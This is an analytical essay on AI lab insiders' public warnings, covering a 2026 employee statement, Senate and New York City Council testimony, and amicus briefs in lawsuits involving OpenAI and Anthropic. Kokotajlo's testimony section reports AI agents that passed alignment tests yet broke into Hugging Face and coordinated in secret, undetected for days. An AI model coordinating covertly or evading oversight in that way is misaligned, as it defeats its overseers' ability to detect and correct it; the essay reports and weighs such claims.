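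They asked only that Washington back work with other countries on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not specify the tools. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance for verifying a slowdown and holding every company to the same rules.

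The need for verification follows from the companies' incentives. Suppose each of two labs would most like only its rival to slow down, then both labs, then neither, and would least like to slow down alone. Each lab then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown to a race. A lab in this position can sincerely ask for a common limit while training models as fast as it can. An agreement would help only if each lab could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

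The signatories included many people who set their companies' policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed with several of his co-founders, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By the next day OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, as the blogger Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

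For Anthropic's staff, the statement largely restated company policy, since Anthropic had publicly called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June. Google and Meta employees had no such endorsement from their companies, but senior colleagues at both had also signed. Zvi found only one major lab, SpaceXAI, conspicuously absent, so a signature from there might have meant more.

OpenAI could endorse this 2026 statement far more easily than SB 1047 because the statement did not oblige it to do anything, while the bill would have imposed specific duties on the company and exposed it to fines. The signatories also addressed the federal government, and Kwon had wanted AI regulation to come from there all along.

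### What a statement backed by employers can show

Employees who sign what their chief executive has signed risk little at work. Some may even have thought it would help their careers. Signing therefore doesn't show sincerity the way a sacrifice would, though there is no particular reason to think they were lying.

A large statement can show, as a lone dissenter cannot, that a worry extends well beyond a few unhappy people. Unlike Saunders and Kokotajlo in 2024, many signatories had current access to their labs' most advanced work. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had criticised the Right to Warn letter, signed. So did Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current employee who had signed that earlier letter by name. Their signatures gave legislators evidence that current staff, as well as disgruntled former staff, feared losing control of AI.

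Most employees did not sign. Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the first evening with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and Zvi reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough, because the LinkedIn totals would include staff who have nothing to do with AI research, and Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. But they are a useful warning against inferring employees' views from the fact that they didn't sign. More than 90% of Anthropic's employees had not signed a statement that their chief executive supported, and many of them may have agreed with it but been too busy or never received an invitation. Not signing is even weaker evidence of what employees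 believe when signing means contradicting their employer, as it did for the 37 people in 2024.

The 1,300 lab employees who signed also disagreed widely about slowing AI down, and the text they signed did not endorse it. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they did not want a pause.

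Zvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and right, because a stronger text would have attracted fewer signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, accused the signatories of playing down the danger. He objected to their opening line, that a better future with AI is "not guaranteed", because some experts think catastrophe is more likely than not. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean anything from a hacking incident to human extinction, a weakness the Right to Warn letter shared.

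The statement also disclosed nothing that the labs had kept secret. Anthropic had already published research on AI systems that help build their successors, and OpenAI had itself announced the Hugging Face break-in. Saunders alone had given senators something specific to investigate about OpenAI's security, which another thousand signatures on a general warning would not have done.

### Whether a slowdown would serve the leading labs

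According to Zvi, some critics dismissed the effort as a pursuit of profit, and others saw the beginnings of international tyranny. The suspicion about profit is reasonable, because a limit on new development could protect the leading companies. OpenAI could also afford expensive tests and inspections more easily than a start-up could, and rules against releasing powerful models openly could remove some of its cheapest competitors.

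Opponents of SB 1047 had made a similar argument in 2024, saying that compliance costs could cripple small businesses. The charge of self-interest was less convincing then, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill that would supposedly have protected them. In 2026 the largest labs supported the proposal, so their motives deserved closer attention.

The leading labs also have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Axios described the AI build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, and a lab that has borrowed or raised money for data centres needs better products to pay for them. A shared limit on capability would hold back the leading company while others caught up. Staff of smaller labs such as Thinking Machines also signed, and they would have had little commercial reason to do so if they expected the result to shut their labs out. One OpenAI signatory argued that the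 signatories were asking the government for something the labs could not do on their own.

Whether the critics are right depends on rules that nobody had yet written. A ceiling that only the most advanced models could reach would mainly restrain the leading developers, while a licence that every developer needed would favour them. The signatories asked for tools without choosing between such designs, so supporters and critics could each assume the design that suited their argument. Self-interest would not make the warning false, because a company can profit from a safety rule that is also necessary.

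Some lawmakers soon went beyond what the signatories had requested. When Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the statement on 4 August, he also called for mandatory rules. A month later Senator Scott Wiener joined Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, who had also written state AI safety laws, in an appeal to the labs, which his office announced in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

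In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the three asked every frontier lab to immediately negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of development, with independent checks on each lab's compliance. After the 2024 veto, Wiener had said voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". He and his colleagues now wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that a pact would not replace legislation.

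The labs had said they weren't slowing down because none of them could do it alone. The lawmakers' appeal tested that explanation by asking them to slow down together. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, had already pointed out that antitrust law may be an obstacle for competitors who agree to limit their output. That would be a good reason for the labs to ask the government for legal protection, but it would not stop them from publishing the terms they would accept.

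## Former employees' testimony to the US Senate and the New York City Council

Saunders and Kokotajlo had both signed the Right to Warn letter and written to Newsom together. Saunders then testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024, and Kokotajlo to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026. No AI company testified at the Senate hearing, but representatives of four companies testified in New York on the same day as the former employees.

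### The four Senate witnesses

The four witnesses at the Senate hearing, subtitled "Insiders' Perspectives", differed widely in how close their work had been to the most advanced models. Saunders had worked closest to them, spending three years on the OpenAI team, later named Superalignment, that researched how people could understand and control AI systems.

Toner served on OpenAI's nonprofit board but was never an employee. While on the board, she worked full time at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. She told the senators that her testimony also drew on her research and conversations with people across the industry, so some of what she said about the labs was second-hand.

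Mitchell joined Google in 2016. She and her colleagues introduced model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Harris worked at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023, on teams that dealt with election interference and responsible AI. He trained as a sociologist and told the senators that artificial general intelligence was outside his field.

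The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), the official page for the hearing, lists Toner and Harris by their later posts in research and policy. But Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, described all four witnesses as people who had left AI companies over safety. Only Saunders gave that as his own reason. Hawley gave a similar account of Toner's departure, and Toner did not dispute it. Mitchell and Harris did not explain why they had left Google and Meta.

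### What Saunders told the senators

Saunders's evidence ranged from things he had seen at work to advice on federal law.

| Statement | Kind of claim | What he based it on |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 | Observation | His own work at OpenAI |
| OpenAI repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigorous testing | Observation, with a judgement about what counts as rigorous | His own work and what colleagues told him |
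| A new OpenAI model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Second-hand observation | Information that came out after he left |
| Someone could plausibly build artificial general intelligence in as little as three years | Forecast | Recent progress |
| There was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years | Forecast | His own estimate, which he said many OpenAI colleagues shared |
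| Congress should require outside testing and protect whistleblowers | Policy | His experience of OpenAI's testing and exit agreements |

Saunders had resigned seven months before OpenAI announced o1, the model in his claim about biological threats, so he must have relied on what the company published or on what other people told him. The claim is also narrower than it may have sounded at the hearing. It concerns experts rather than amateurs, planning rather than laboratory work, and a threat scientists already know about. Later in Hendrix's transcript, Saunders treats a model that could help novices make biological weapons as a more serious future danger, one for which OpenAI was not ready.

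Saunders supported his forecast about artificial general intelligence with the new model's results in an international computing competition he had trained for at school. OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. That is evidence of fast progress in programming, but his definition of artificial general intelligence covers most economically valuable work, and he acknowledged that "significant gaps" remained.

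He gave the 10% figure only at the end of the hearing, when Blumenthal invited the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. He added that it would probably take longer than three years, which someone trying to frighten the senators would have had little reason to say. His argument also didn't depend on a high probability. He had felt unable to stay at an organisation that was not preparing for a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and he thought Congress should prepare even if the danger was five or ten years away.

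His recommendations on whistleblowing came most directly from his own experience. He described OpenAI's exit agreement and attached the Right to Warn letter to his written testimony. He asked for a government office where potential whistleblowers could contact people who understood the technology, and for legal protection for reporting risks to society as well as breaches of law. Toner added that without that protection, an engineer would have to guess whether a safety concern was close enough to a financial offence for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect them.

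### Which harms mattered most

The four witnesses disagreed about what should worry lawmakers. Saunders spoke about stolen models, biological weapons and systems that might deceive the people supervising them. Toner told the senators that several labs were seriously trying to build human-level AI, and that many of the people doing it thought success could, at worst, lead to human extinction. She said she did not know how much time there was to prepare or how hard such systems would be to control.

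Mitchell doubted that the idea of human-level AI was useful. She said she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in a system, and that pursuing it "might be inherently problematic". She preferred models built for specific tasks, because developers could test those more rigorously. Her concerns were that companies collect data without consent, that systems work worse for some groups than others, and that journalists lose work to text generators.

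Harris focused on faked recordings of candidates, sexual images of children and the shrinking of safety teams. He told the senators that the date of artificial general intelligence might not matter much for their purposes. At conferences run by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he had met hundreds of researchers trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and found that they wanted almost the same laws as he did, including liability for AI companies, licences for developers and labels on AI-generated content.

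People who fear different things but want the same laws make a stronger case than people who share one fear, because a mistake about extinction risk would not undermine the argument about election fakes. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, identifies three recurring recommendations: whistleblower protection, more research and training for government staff, and independent oversight with standard reporting. But the subcommittee had chosen the witnesses, and Harris and Saunders had both read and praised its draft framework, so senators should have expected a good deal of agreement.

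The accounts of working life are harder to attribute to the choice of witnesses, because the witnesses had experience of several companies and each described something close to their own job. Harris recalled an acquaintance who avoided safety teams because their successes are things that do not happen, so their staff "can never show impact". Mitchell said that people who worked on safety and ethics were promoted more slowly for the same reason, and so rarely reached posts where they could change a company. Saunders said that OpenAI's goal of "research velocity" made it reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow researchers down.

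Harris said that Hugging Face, where his fellow witness Mitchell was chief ethics scientist, still hosted copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. According to Stanford researchers, its training data had included images of child sexual abuse. He added that he did not expect Mitchell to answer for the company, since she was appearing in a personal capacity. She said she had not known about this and wanted to follow up with him.

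The two also differed on models that anyone can download. Harris opposed any exemption for them, because a developer can never recall a dangerous one. Mitchell described a range of options, including rules that make users identify themselves or complete training before they get access. She had gained expertise in such rules by working on them at Hugging Face. She was independent of Google but not of the industry, because Hugging Face had a stake in how these models were regulated.

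### What the senators asked and what Congress did next

Seven senators asked questions, and several used their time for subjects on which they already had bills, such as Amy Klobuchar on election fakes and Marsha Blackburn on online privacy. Dick Durbin asked whether the government could regulate a technology that the companies understood better than it did. Alex Padilla asked about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models. John Kennedy told the witnesses that the public, and often he himself, did not understand what they were talking about.

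Hawley came closest to testing a witness when he asked Toner whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said that it depended on how fast the company's research advanced. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was "somewhat less concerned" if they were wrong.

When Hawley asked about the inaccurate information that Altman had given OpenAI's board, Toner cited Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India. Kokotajlo had made much the same allegation from hearsay, and Toner, as a director, was far better placed to know. But she described the incident as already reported in the press, presumably because of her confidentiality duties, so the senators could not tell how much she was confirming herself.

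Saunders's claim about security gaps was the most checkable of the day, but no senator asked him when the gaps had existed, whether he had reported them or whether OpenAI had closed them. Blumenthal instead read out a critical statement by Jan Leike, Saunders's former manager, and asked the witnesses whether they agreed, and Saunders and Mitchell said they did.

The hearing did not lead quickly to a law. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework called for licences, an independent oversight body, labels on AI content and liability for harm, but on the day of the hearing it was still only a set of principles. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would put the most advanced systems through a federal testing programme. A year later Congress had still "proven inactive" on AI, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News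 as *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). President Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax", and the agreement he had signed with the companies relied on voluntary steps.

Former Meta staff also testified to the Senate in 2025. In April, Sarah Wynn-Williams, once a director of public policy at Facebook, told a Judiciary subcommittee that Meta's Llama models had contributed to Chinese advances in AI. Meta called her testimony false. She had left the company in 2017, years before Llama existed, so she had no direct inside knowledge of this. In September, the former Meta researchers Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage testified about their own field of work, saying that the company had suppressed research into harm to children in virtual reality. Meta denied this too.

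### Coxon's resignation and testimony

With Congress stalled, states and cities began to write their own rules. The New York hearing brought together all 51 council members for the first time since 2022 to consider ten AI bills. It lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, including the questioners, who averaged less than six minutes each, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* (2026) reported the city's claim that no other government in the world had held such a hearing. That can be true only in a narrow sense, since the Senate had questioned former insiders two years earlier.

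Jacob Coxon, then a little-known engineer at Anthropic, announced his resignation in September 2026 in a series of social media posts that attracted worldwide attention. He wrote that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, ABC News reported.

By the time Coxon testified, the heads of both his former employers had publicly accepted part of his argument. He went well beyond them, telling the council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that the result could be human extinction. That condition makes his prediction harder to check, because if governments impose strict rules and no catastrophe follows, he could say that the path had changed.

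His observations are easier to assess. According to Gioino, he said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he was in effect trying to automate himself, and that AI was nearly capable of it. He could know this from his own work. He also said that people no longer carefully check AI-written code. That statement covered the companies in general, but his recent knowledge was of Anthropic, so it is much weaker evidence about Google or Meta.

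Coxon blamed a start-up habit of releasing products quickly and fixing them later, which he thought acceptable for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. Saunders had given a similar explanation in 2024 for OpenAI's release dates. Neither man could show from one or two workplaces that the whole industry behaved this way, but the similarity between their explanations makes it harder to dismiss either account as a quarrel with a single manager.

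### Kokotajlo on safety tests

Kokotajlo, who by then ran a forecasting organisation called the AI Futures Project, appeared by video link. He spoke mainly about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. He said the labs were poor at noticing the problem and would get much worse at it. He compared the field to psychology more than to engineering, because developers train AI systems rather than designing them part by part.

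Kokotajlo drew his evidence from OpenAI's disclosure about the agents that broke into Hugging Face, not from his own time at the company. He said those agents had received reasonable-looking scores on OpenAI's alignment tests, yet they coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. If systems that later misbehave can score well, a good score is weak grounds for trusting the next system. He concluded that AI companies were unusually likely to think they had solved the problem when they had only applied "duct tape that will fall off later".

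One incident cannot show how often the tests fail. A council member could have followed up on his point by asking OpenAI's representative how many systems had passed the tests and then misbehaved.

### Turner and Google's Pentagon contract

Alex Turner, who also testified by video link, told the council how he had tried to change a company's decision from within. He had already published his account, with dates, that July in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He traces his campaign to January 2026, when federal officers killed two people and he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He soon turned to military contracts. In February the Pentagon threatened to penalise Anthropic unless it dropped contract terms against autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, and Turner feared that Google would agree to "all lawful use" of its models.

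He organised a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist such a deal, and about 250 colleagues signed it. He used his holidays to draft the 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures that he later described to the council. The draft barred untargeted profiling of people and autonomous targeting without human control, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body would have advised on contracts. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but would have had to disclose any such decision to the company's AI staff in a yearly report.

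Dean met Turner for lunch on 17 March and did not take up a suggestion that he lead the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the draft directly to Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy executives evaluate it. By Turner's account, they did not respond at first. One then referred him to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but warned that he would not hear back for months. On 27 April the press reported that Google had signed. Turner left in June.

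Turner told the council that the executives "never finished evaluating" his proposal. He makes the same accusation in his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but adds that he still does not know what happened and that there may have been a legitimate complication. He knew directly only that nobody had told him of a finished evaluation. He also told the council that Google's deal came with no restrictions against killer robots or mass spying. He writes much the same in the essay, but explains that the contract contained non-binding language about what the Pentagon "should not" do. Turner may be right that this language makes no practical difference, but council members needed to know about it to judge for themselves.

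Other passages in *Why I left Google DeepMind* make Turner a more convincing witness. He reports that Google apparently withdrew from bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which counts against his portrait of the company. When Dean left Google in August, Turner added a note welcoming the decision but saying that no public information linked it to the Pentagon deal. He also warns readers that they cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

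Other evidence supports his account of a wider dispute, but not his account of what happened to his draft. More than 600 employees, including Turner, signed a letter asking Google's chief executive to refuse classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* quotes the letter and reports that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said the company had responded to staff concerns by encouraging employees to trust its leaders. Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) cites three current employees and one former employee who described tensions inside the lab, and it lists the fight over defence contracts among the causes of the unraveling.

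Turner's account of Google's contract negotiations supports his conclusion that a lab's voluntary ethical commitments may not survive pressure from a powerful customer. Google had removed its pledge against building weapons and surveillance technology from its AI principles in February 2025, more than a year before it signed the contract. What Turner saw of the negotiations has little bearing on his broader estimate of a one-in-three chance of an AI takeover, though he had professional reasons for that estimate as a safety researcher.

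### What the companies said about the size of the risk

Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* that the council had originally called Altman and other company heads to testify. The companies sent less senior people. Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, named them as Morgan Dwyer, who ran policy development at OpenAI; Alice Friend and Shane Cahill, policy directors at Google and Meta respectively; and Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. A red team looks for weaknesses and dangerous abilities in a company's own models, so Graham could probably answer detailed questions about testing. The other three worked in policy, so council members had less reason to expect them to know the models firsthand.

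The company representatives said their systems were already improving people's lives and that safety was a priority. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to quantify the worst-case risk, and none gave a number. Dwyer said she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

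Menin's criticism was only partly fair. Nobody has a reliable method for calculating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and a witness who admits this is being more careful than one who produces a figure to satisfy a questioner. Coxon and Turner were more willing to name a probability, but that does not make it accurate. Dwyer was wrong, however, that the number doesn't matter. A city deciding how much inconvenience to accept for safety would reasonably do more about a 20% risk than a 1% one.

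In the more useful part of her answer, which received less attention, Dwyer said that OpenAI should not train models unless it could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control. Lawmakers can ask whether a company meets that standard. They could have asked whether OpenAI had written down such a case for the models it was training at the time, who had reviewed it, and whether the council could read it.

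Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked the companies' representatives which guardrail they would resist hardest and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). A candid answer would have helped legislators more than another statement of commitment, because they would have learned which rule the companies expected to be most costly.

SpaceXAI missed the hearing but appeared at a later one that October. Menin said the company came only after a subpoena and the threat of further legal action, and called its testimony "simply unacceptable", as quoted in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

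### The council's bills

Proposals in the ten bills would make companies disclose information about their AI tools and require third-party approval for AI systems used in the city. Another would give whistleblowers a share of the fines AI companies pay for breaking the law. WNYC's *The NYC Council is tackling AI* described this as a pilot for the first incentive programme of its kind in the country. The company representatives were open to some of the council's suggestions, and Menin told Gioino that she did not want to stifle innovation.

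The whistleblower bill addresses only part of the testimony because it offers whistleblowers a share of fines, which rewards only reports of lawbreaking. Signing the Pentagon contract broke no city law, and leaving AI-written code unchecked would break one only if the council required careful checking by law.

It is unclear whether the council has voted on the ten bills since the hearing, but it has been willing to pass technology laws over companies' objections. *Julie Menin's surveillance pricing ban passes the council* (Tissera, 2026) reports that in November the council approved Menin's ban on surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set individual prices, which companies such as Uber opposed.

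Some other speakers wanted the council to look at different problems. The EPIC (2026) witness, a lawyer for a privacy organisation, urged members to address harms AI was already causing New Yorkers. Harris and Mitchell had made a similar case to the Senate. Legislators who remember only the extinction forecasts from either hearing could easily overlook the harms for which evidence already exists.

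### How well each hearing tested the witnesses

The New York hearing gave the companies a chance to reply, which the Senate hearing did not.

| | US Senate, 2024 | New York City Council, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the former insiders? | The subcommittee | The council, which subpoenaed two of the three |
| Did companies testify? | No | Yes, through representatives they picked |
| Did the lead questioners have a stake? | Yes, Blumenthal and Hawley had their own framework | Yes, Menin was promoting the package of bills |
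| Who faced the sharpest reported challenge? | Hugging Face, from Harris | OpenAI, from Menin |

When Saunders described OpenAI's security, he knew that nobody from the company would speak that afternoon. Turner, however, knew that a Google policy director was due to testify on the same day, so a false statement about the contract would have been riskier for him, and Google's silence on a point would have meant more. But the companies' staff sat on a separate panel and could not question the former employees, so only council members could put one panel's claims to the other.

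Both legislatures also sought out critics. Menin said before the hearing that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard", and she invited more of them to come forward, confidentially if they preferred. None of the seven former insiders at the two hearings argued that the labs could manage the risks without new rules. Some current and former staff do hold that view, and hearing from one under oath would have helped lawmakers judge how widely the witnesses' concerns were shared.

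The subpoenas did little to correct this, since Kokotajlo and Turner were already public critics. They may have helped protect the two men, because a former employer would find it harder to sue over truthful, compelled answers than over a voluntary speech. If so, the council could have used the same power better by calling people who had never spoken publicly, such as the two executives who received Turner's draft. Their replies, and the messages Turner says he sent them, would have settled whether anyone finished evaluating the draft before Google signed.

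## Employees and former employees in court

Lab employees have taken part in court cases by signing amicus briefs and by testifying at trial. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, did both in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She and eleven other former employees offered a brief in April 2025, which the judge did not accept, and she testified before the jury in May 2026.

### The former OpenAI employees' brief

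Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in February 2018 and started a rival, xAI, in 2023. The next year he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. He claimed that they had accepted more than $44 million in donations from him on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

Since 2019 OpenAI had raised money from investors through a for-profit arm that its nonprofit controlled. By early 2025 it planned to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company and pay for charitable projects, but would no longer control it.

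On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to accept a brief supporting Musk, according to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Sharon Goldman, Fortune, 2025) lists their names. Four of them had signed the Right to Warn letter: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, filed their request.

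The twelve argued that the nonprofit's control was a critical condition of their involvement, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The nonprofit's directors could hold back a profitable model because it was dangerous, even if investors lost everything, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider those losses.

All twelve had worked at OpenAI at some point between 2018 and 2024, so they could describe what managers told staff about the nonprofit's role. But Musk based his claim largely on emails that he and OpenAI's other founders exchanged between 2015 and 2017. None of the twelve worked there then, so they could say little about what Altman had promised him.

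Todor Markov, one of the twelve, added a three-page declaration, a written statement normally signed under penalty of perjury. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too. He wrote that OpenAI's charter, its published promise to develop AI safely and for everyone's benefit, had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic staff without restraining the company.

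Some evidence for the first accusation was already public, in the incorporation papers that Altman had signed, perhaps without reading them closely. The accusation about the charter is much harder to check, because an executive who lied about exit contracts might still have meant what the charter promised and later broken that promise under commercial pressure.

Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won, so his support for the lawsuit was a fairly good example of a statement against interest. However, he had by then moved to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and any Anthropic shares he owned might have gained value.

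OpenAI did not respond directly to the accusations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", but the former employees feared that the nonprofit would lose control of the company, not that it would close. OpenAI also said that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was itself a public benefit corporation. This was a better reply, since Markov evidently found that structure acceptable at his new employer. The former employees could answer that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had promised its donors and staff something stricter.

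### Why the judge refused the brief

Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) addressed the request in a footnote to her 1 May *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. She wrote that the brief contained "factual assertions" and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve.

Her reason makes sense because she was deciding whether to dismiss Musk's claims, as OpenAI and its fellow defendant Microsoft had asked. They argued that he would have no valid legal claim even if every fact he alleged were true, as Piedmont Exedra's *Judge’s ruling gives Musk green light to press forward* explains. To assess that argument, the judge was already assuming that OpenAI had broken its promises, so hearing it from twelve more people could not help her decide whether the promises had any legal force.

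The judge did not find that the former employees were wrong or unreliable. In the same footnote, she refused to consider some court documents that OpenAI submitted, because she did not find those helpful either. She also let several of Musk's claims continue, including fraud and breach of a charitable trust, which is a binding duty to use a gift for the donor's purpose.

Gonzalez Rogers had accepted two other briefs in the case a few months earlier, according to *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*. Musk was then seeking a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the restructuring until the trial. Judges must consider whether such an order would serve the public interest, and outsiders can have useful views on that.

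One brief came from Encode, an advocacy group that had co-sponsored SB 1047. Encode (2024) argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control over how AGI changes society, an argument that did not require firsthand knowledge of OpenAI. Microsoft opposed Encode's request, according to a list of filings published by Law360, but the judge granted it. The other brief came from Delaware's attorney general, whose office was already investigating the restructuring, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware’s Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

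Gonzalez Rogers was strict about the form of evidence from the parties themselves. Musk's side claimed that OpenAI had told investors not to fund its rivals, and submitted three newspaper articles to support this. She called newspaper articles "classic hearsay" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) and gave little weight to the ones submitted. She noted that xAI had not found one investor willing to confirm the claim in a sworn statement. Other sworn statements arrived too late for OpenAI to answer, and most described what was "common knowledge" among investors.

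OpenAI submitted a sworn denial from Altman. He had an obvious interest in denying the claim, but he was describing what he himself had told investors.

Many public statements by dissenting insiders would do badly by this standard. Saunders and Kokotajlo's 2024 letter to Newsom, for example, relied mostly on press reports. A governor can consider such material and have his staff investigate it. A judge has no investigators and relies on the two sides to test each other's evidence. To use what the former employees knew, Musk's lawyers had to call them as witnesses and let OpenAI's lawyers question them.

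### The brief for Anthropic

In March 2026, lab employees filed another amicus brief, this time against the US government. Anthropic had refused to drop its contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, then carried out its threat to penalise the company by designating it a supply-chain risk and telling military contractors to stop doing business with it.

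No other American company has received that designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about the risks of unrestricted military use.

Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asked to file a brief supporting Anthropic. All of them signed in a personal capacity. According to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026), they warned that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's competitiveness in AI. Their experience of the industry gave them some basis for this forecast.

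Judge Rita Lin accepted the brief three days later in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (Lin, 2026). She granted all five requests before her without commenting on any of them, and said that anyone else could file a brief on the injunction without permission. Her acceptance is therefore little evidence that she thought highly of the brief. The other four requests came from Microsoft, former military leaders, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, and a group that included civil liberties organisations. Catholic theologians and an association of app developers soon joined them.

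On 26 March Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. She found that the company would probably succeed in showing that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied it a fair process. Her order reportedly quoted the employees' point that the government's action would chill professional debate about AI. The employees were well placed to make that point, even without knowing what Anthropic and the department had said in private. A researcher at Google or OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether criticising military uses of AI would bring the same punishment on their own lab.

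On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and cancelled the designation. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, ruled against Anthropic in a parallel case. It held that the secretary had reasonably concluded that Claude was a supply-chain risk and had not violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. The government's appeal in the California case was still before the Ninth Circuit in October.

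| | Former OpenAI employees, April 2025 | OpenAI and Google employees, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Side they supported | Musk, against OpenAI | Anthropic, against the government |
| Did they still work at the labs? | No | Yes |
| What they mainly offered | Accounts of what OpenAI had said and done | Views on how the designation would affect AI work |
| What the judge was deciding | Whether Musk's allegations, if true, would amount to legal claims | Whether to suspend the government's measures |
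| Judge's response | Refused | Accepted |

The former OpenAI employees had more inside information than the group supporting Anthropic, which was partly why the judge refused their brief. Judges can safely hear a wide range of opinions because both sides can answer them with arguments. If a judge relied on a brief for facts, the company could not question the signatories about what they had seen, how well they remembered it or what they had left out.

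The two judges may also have differed in how readily they accepted briefs. Lin accepted them from nearly everyone who asked, and she was considering an injunction, as Gonzalez Rogers had been when she accepted Encode's brief. With only two judges to compare, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the content of the briefs.

### Whether the signatories opposed their own employers

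News reports presented the Anthropic brief as a show of solidarity across rival companies. Signing it took less defiance than signing the OpenAI brief, because neither Google nor OpenAI was a defendant and the signatories did not have to contradict anything their companies had told the court.

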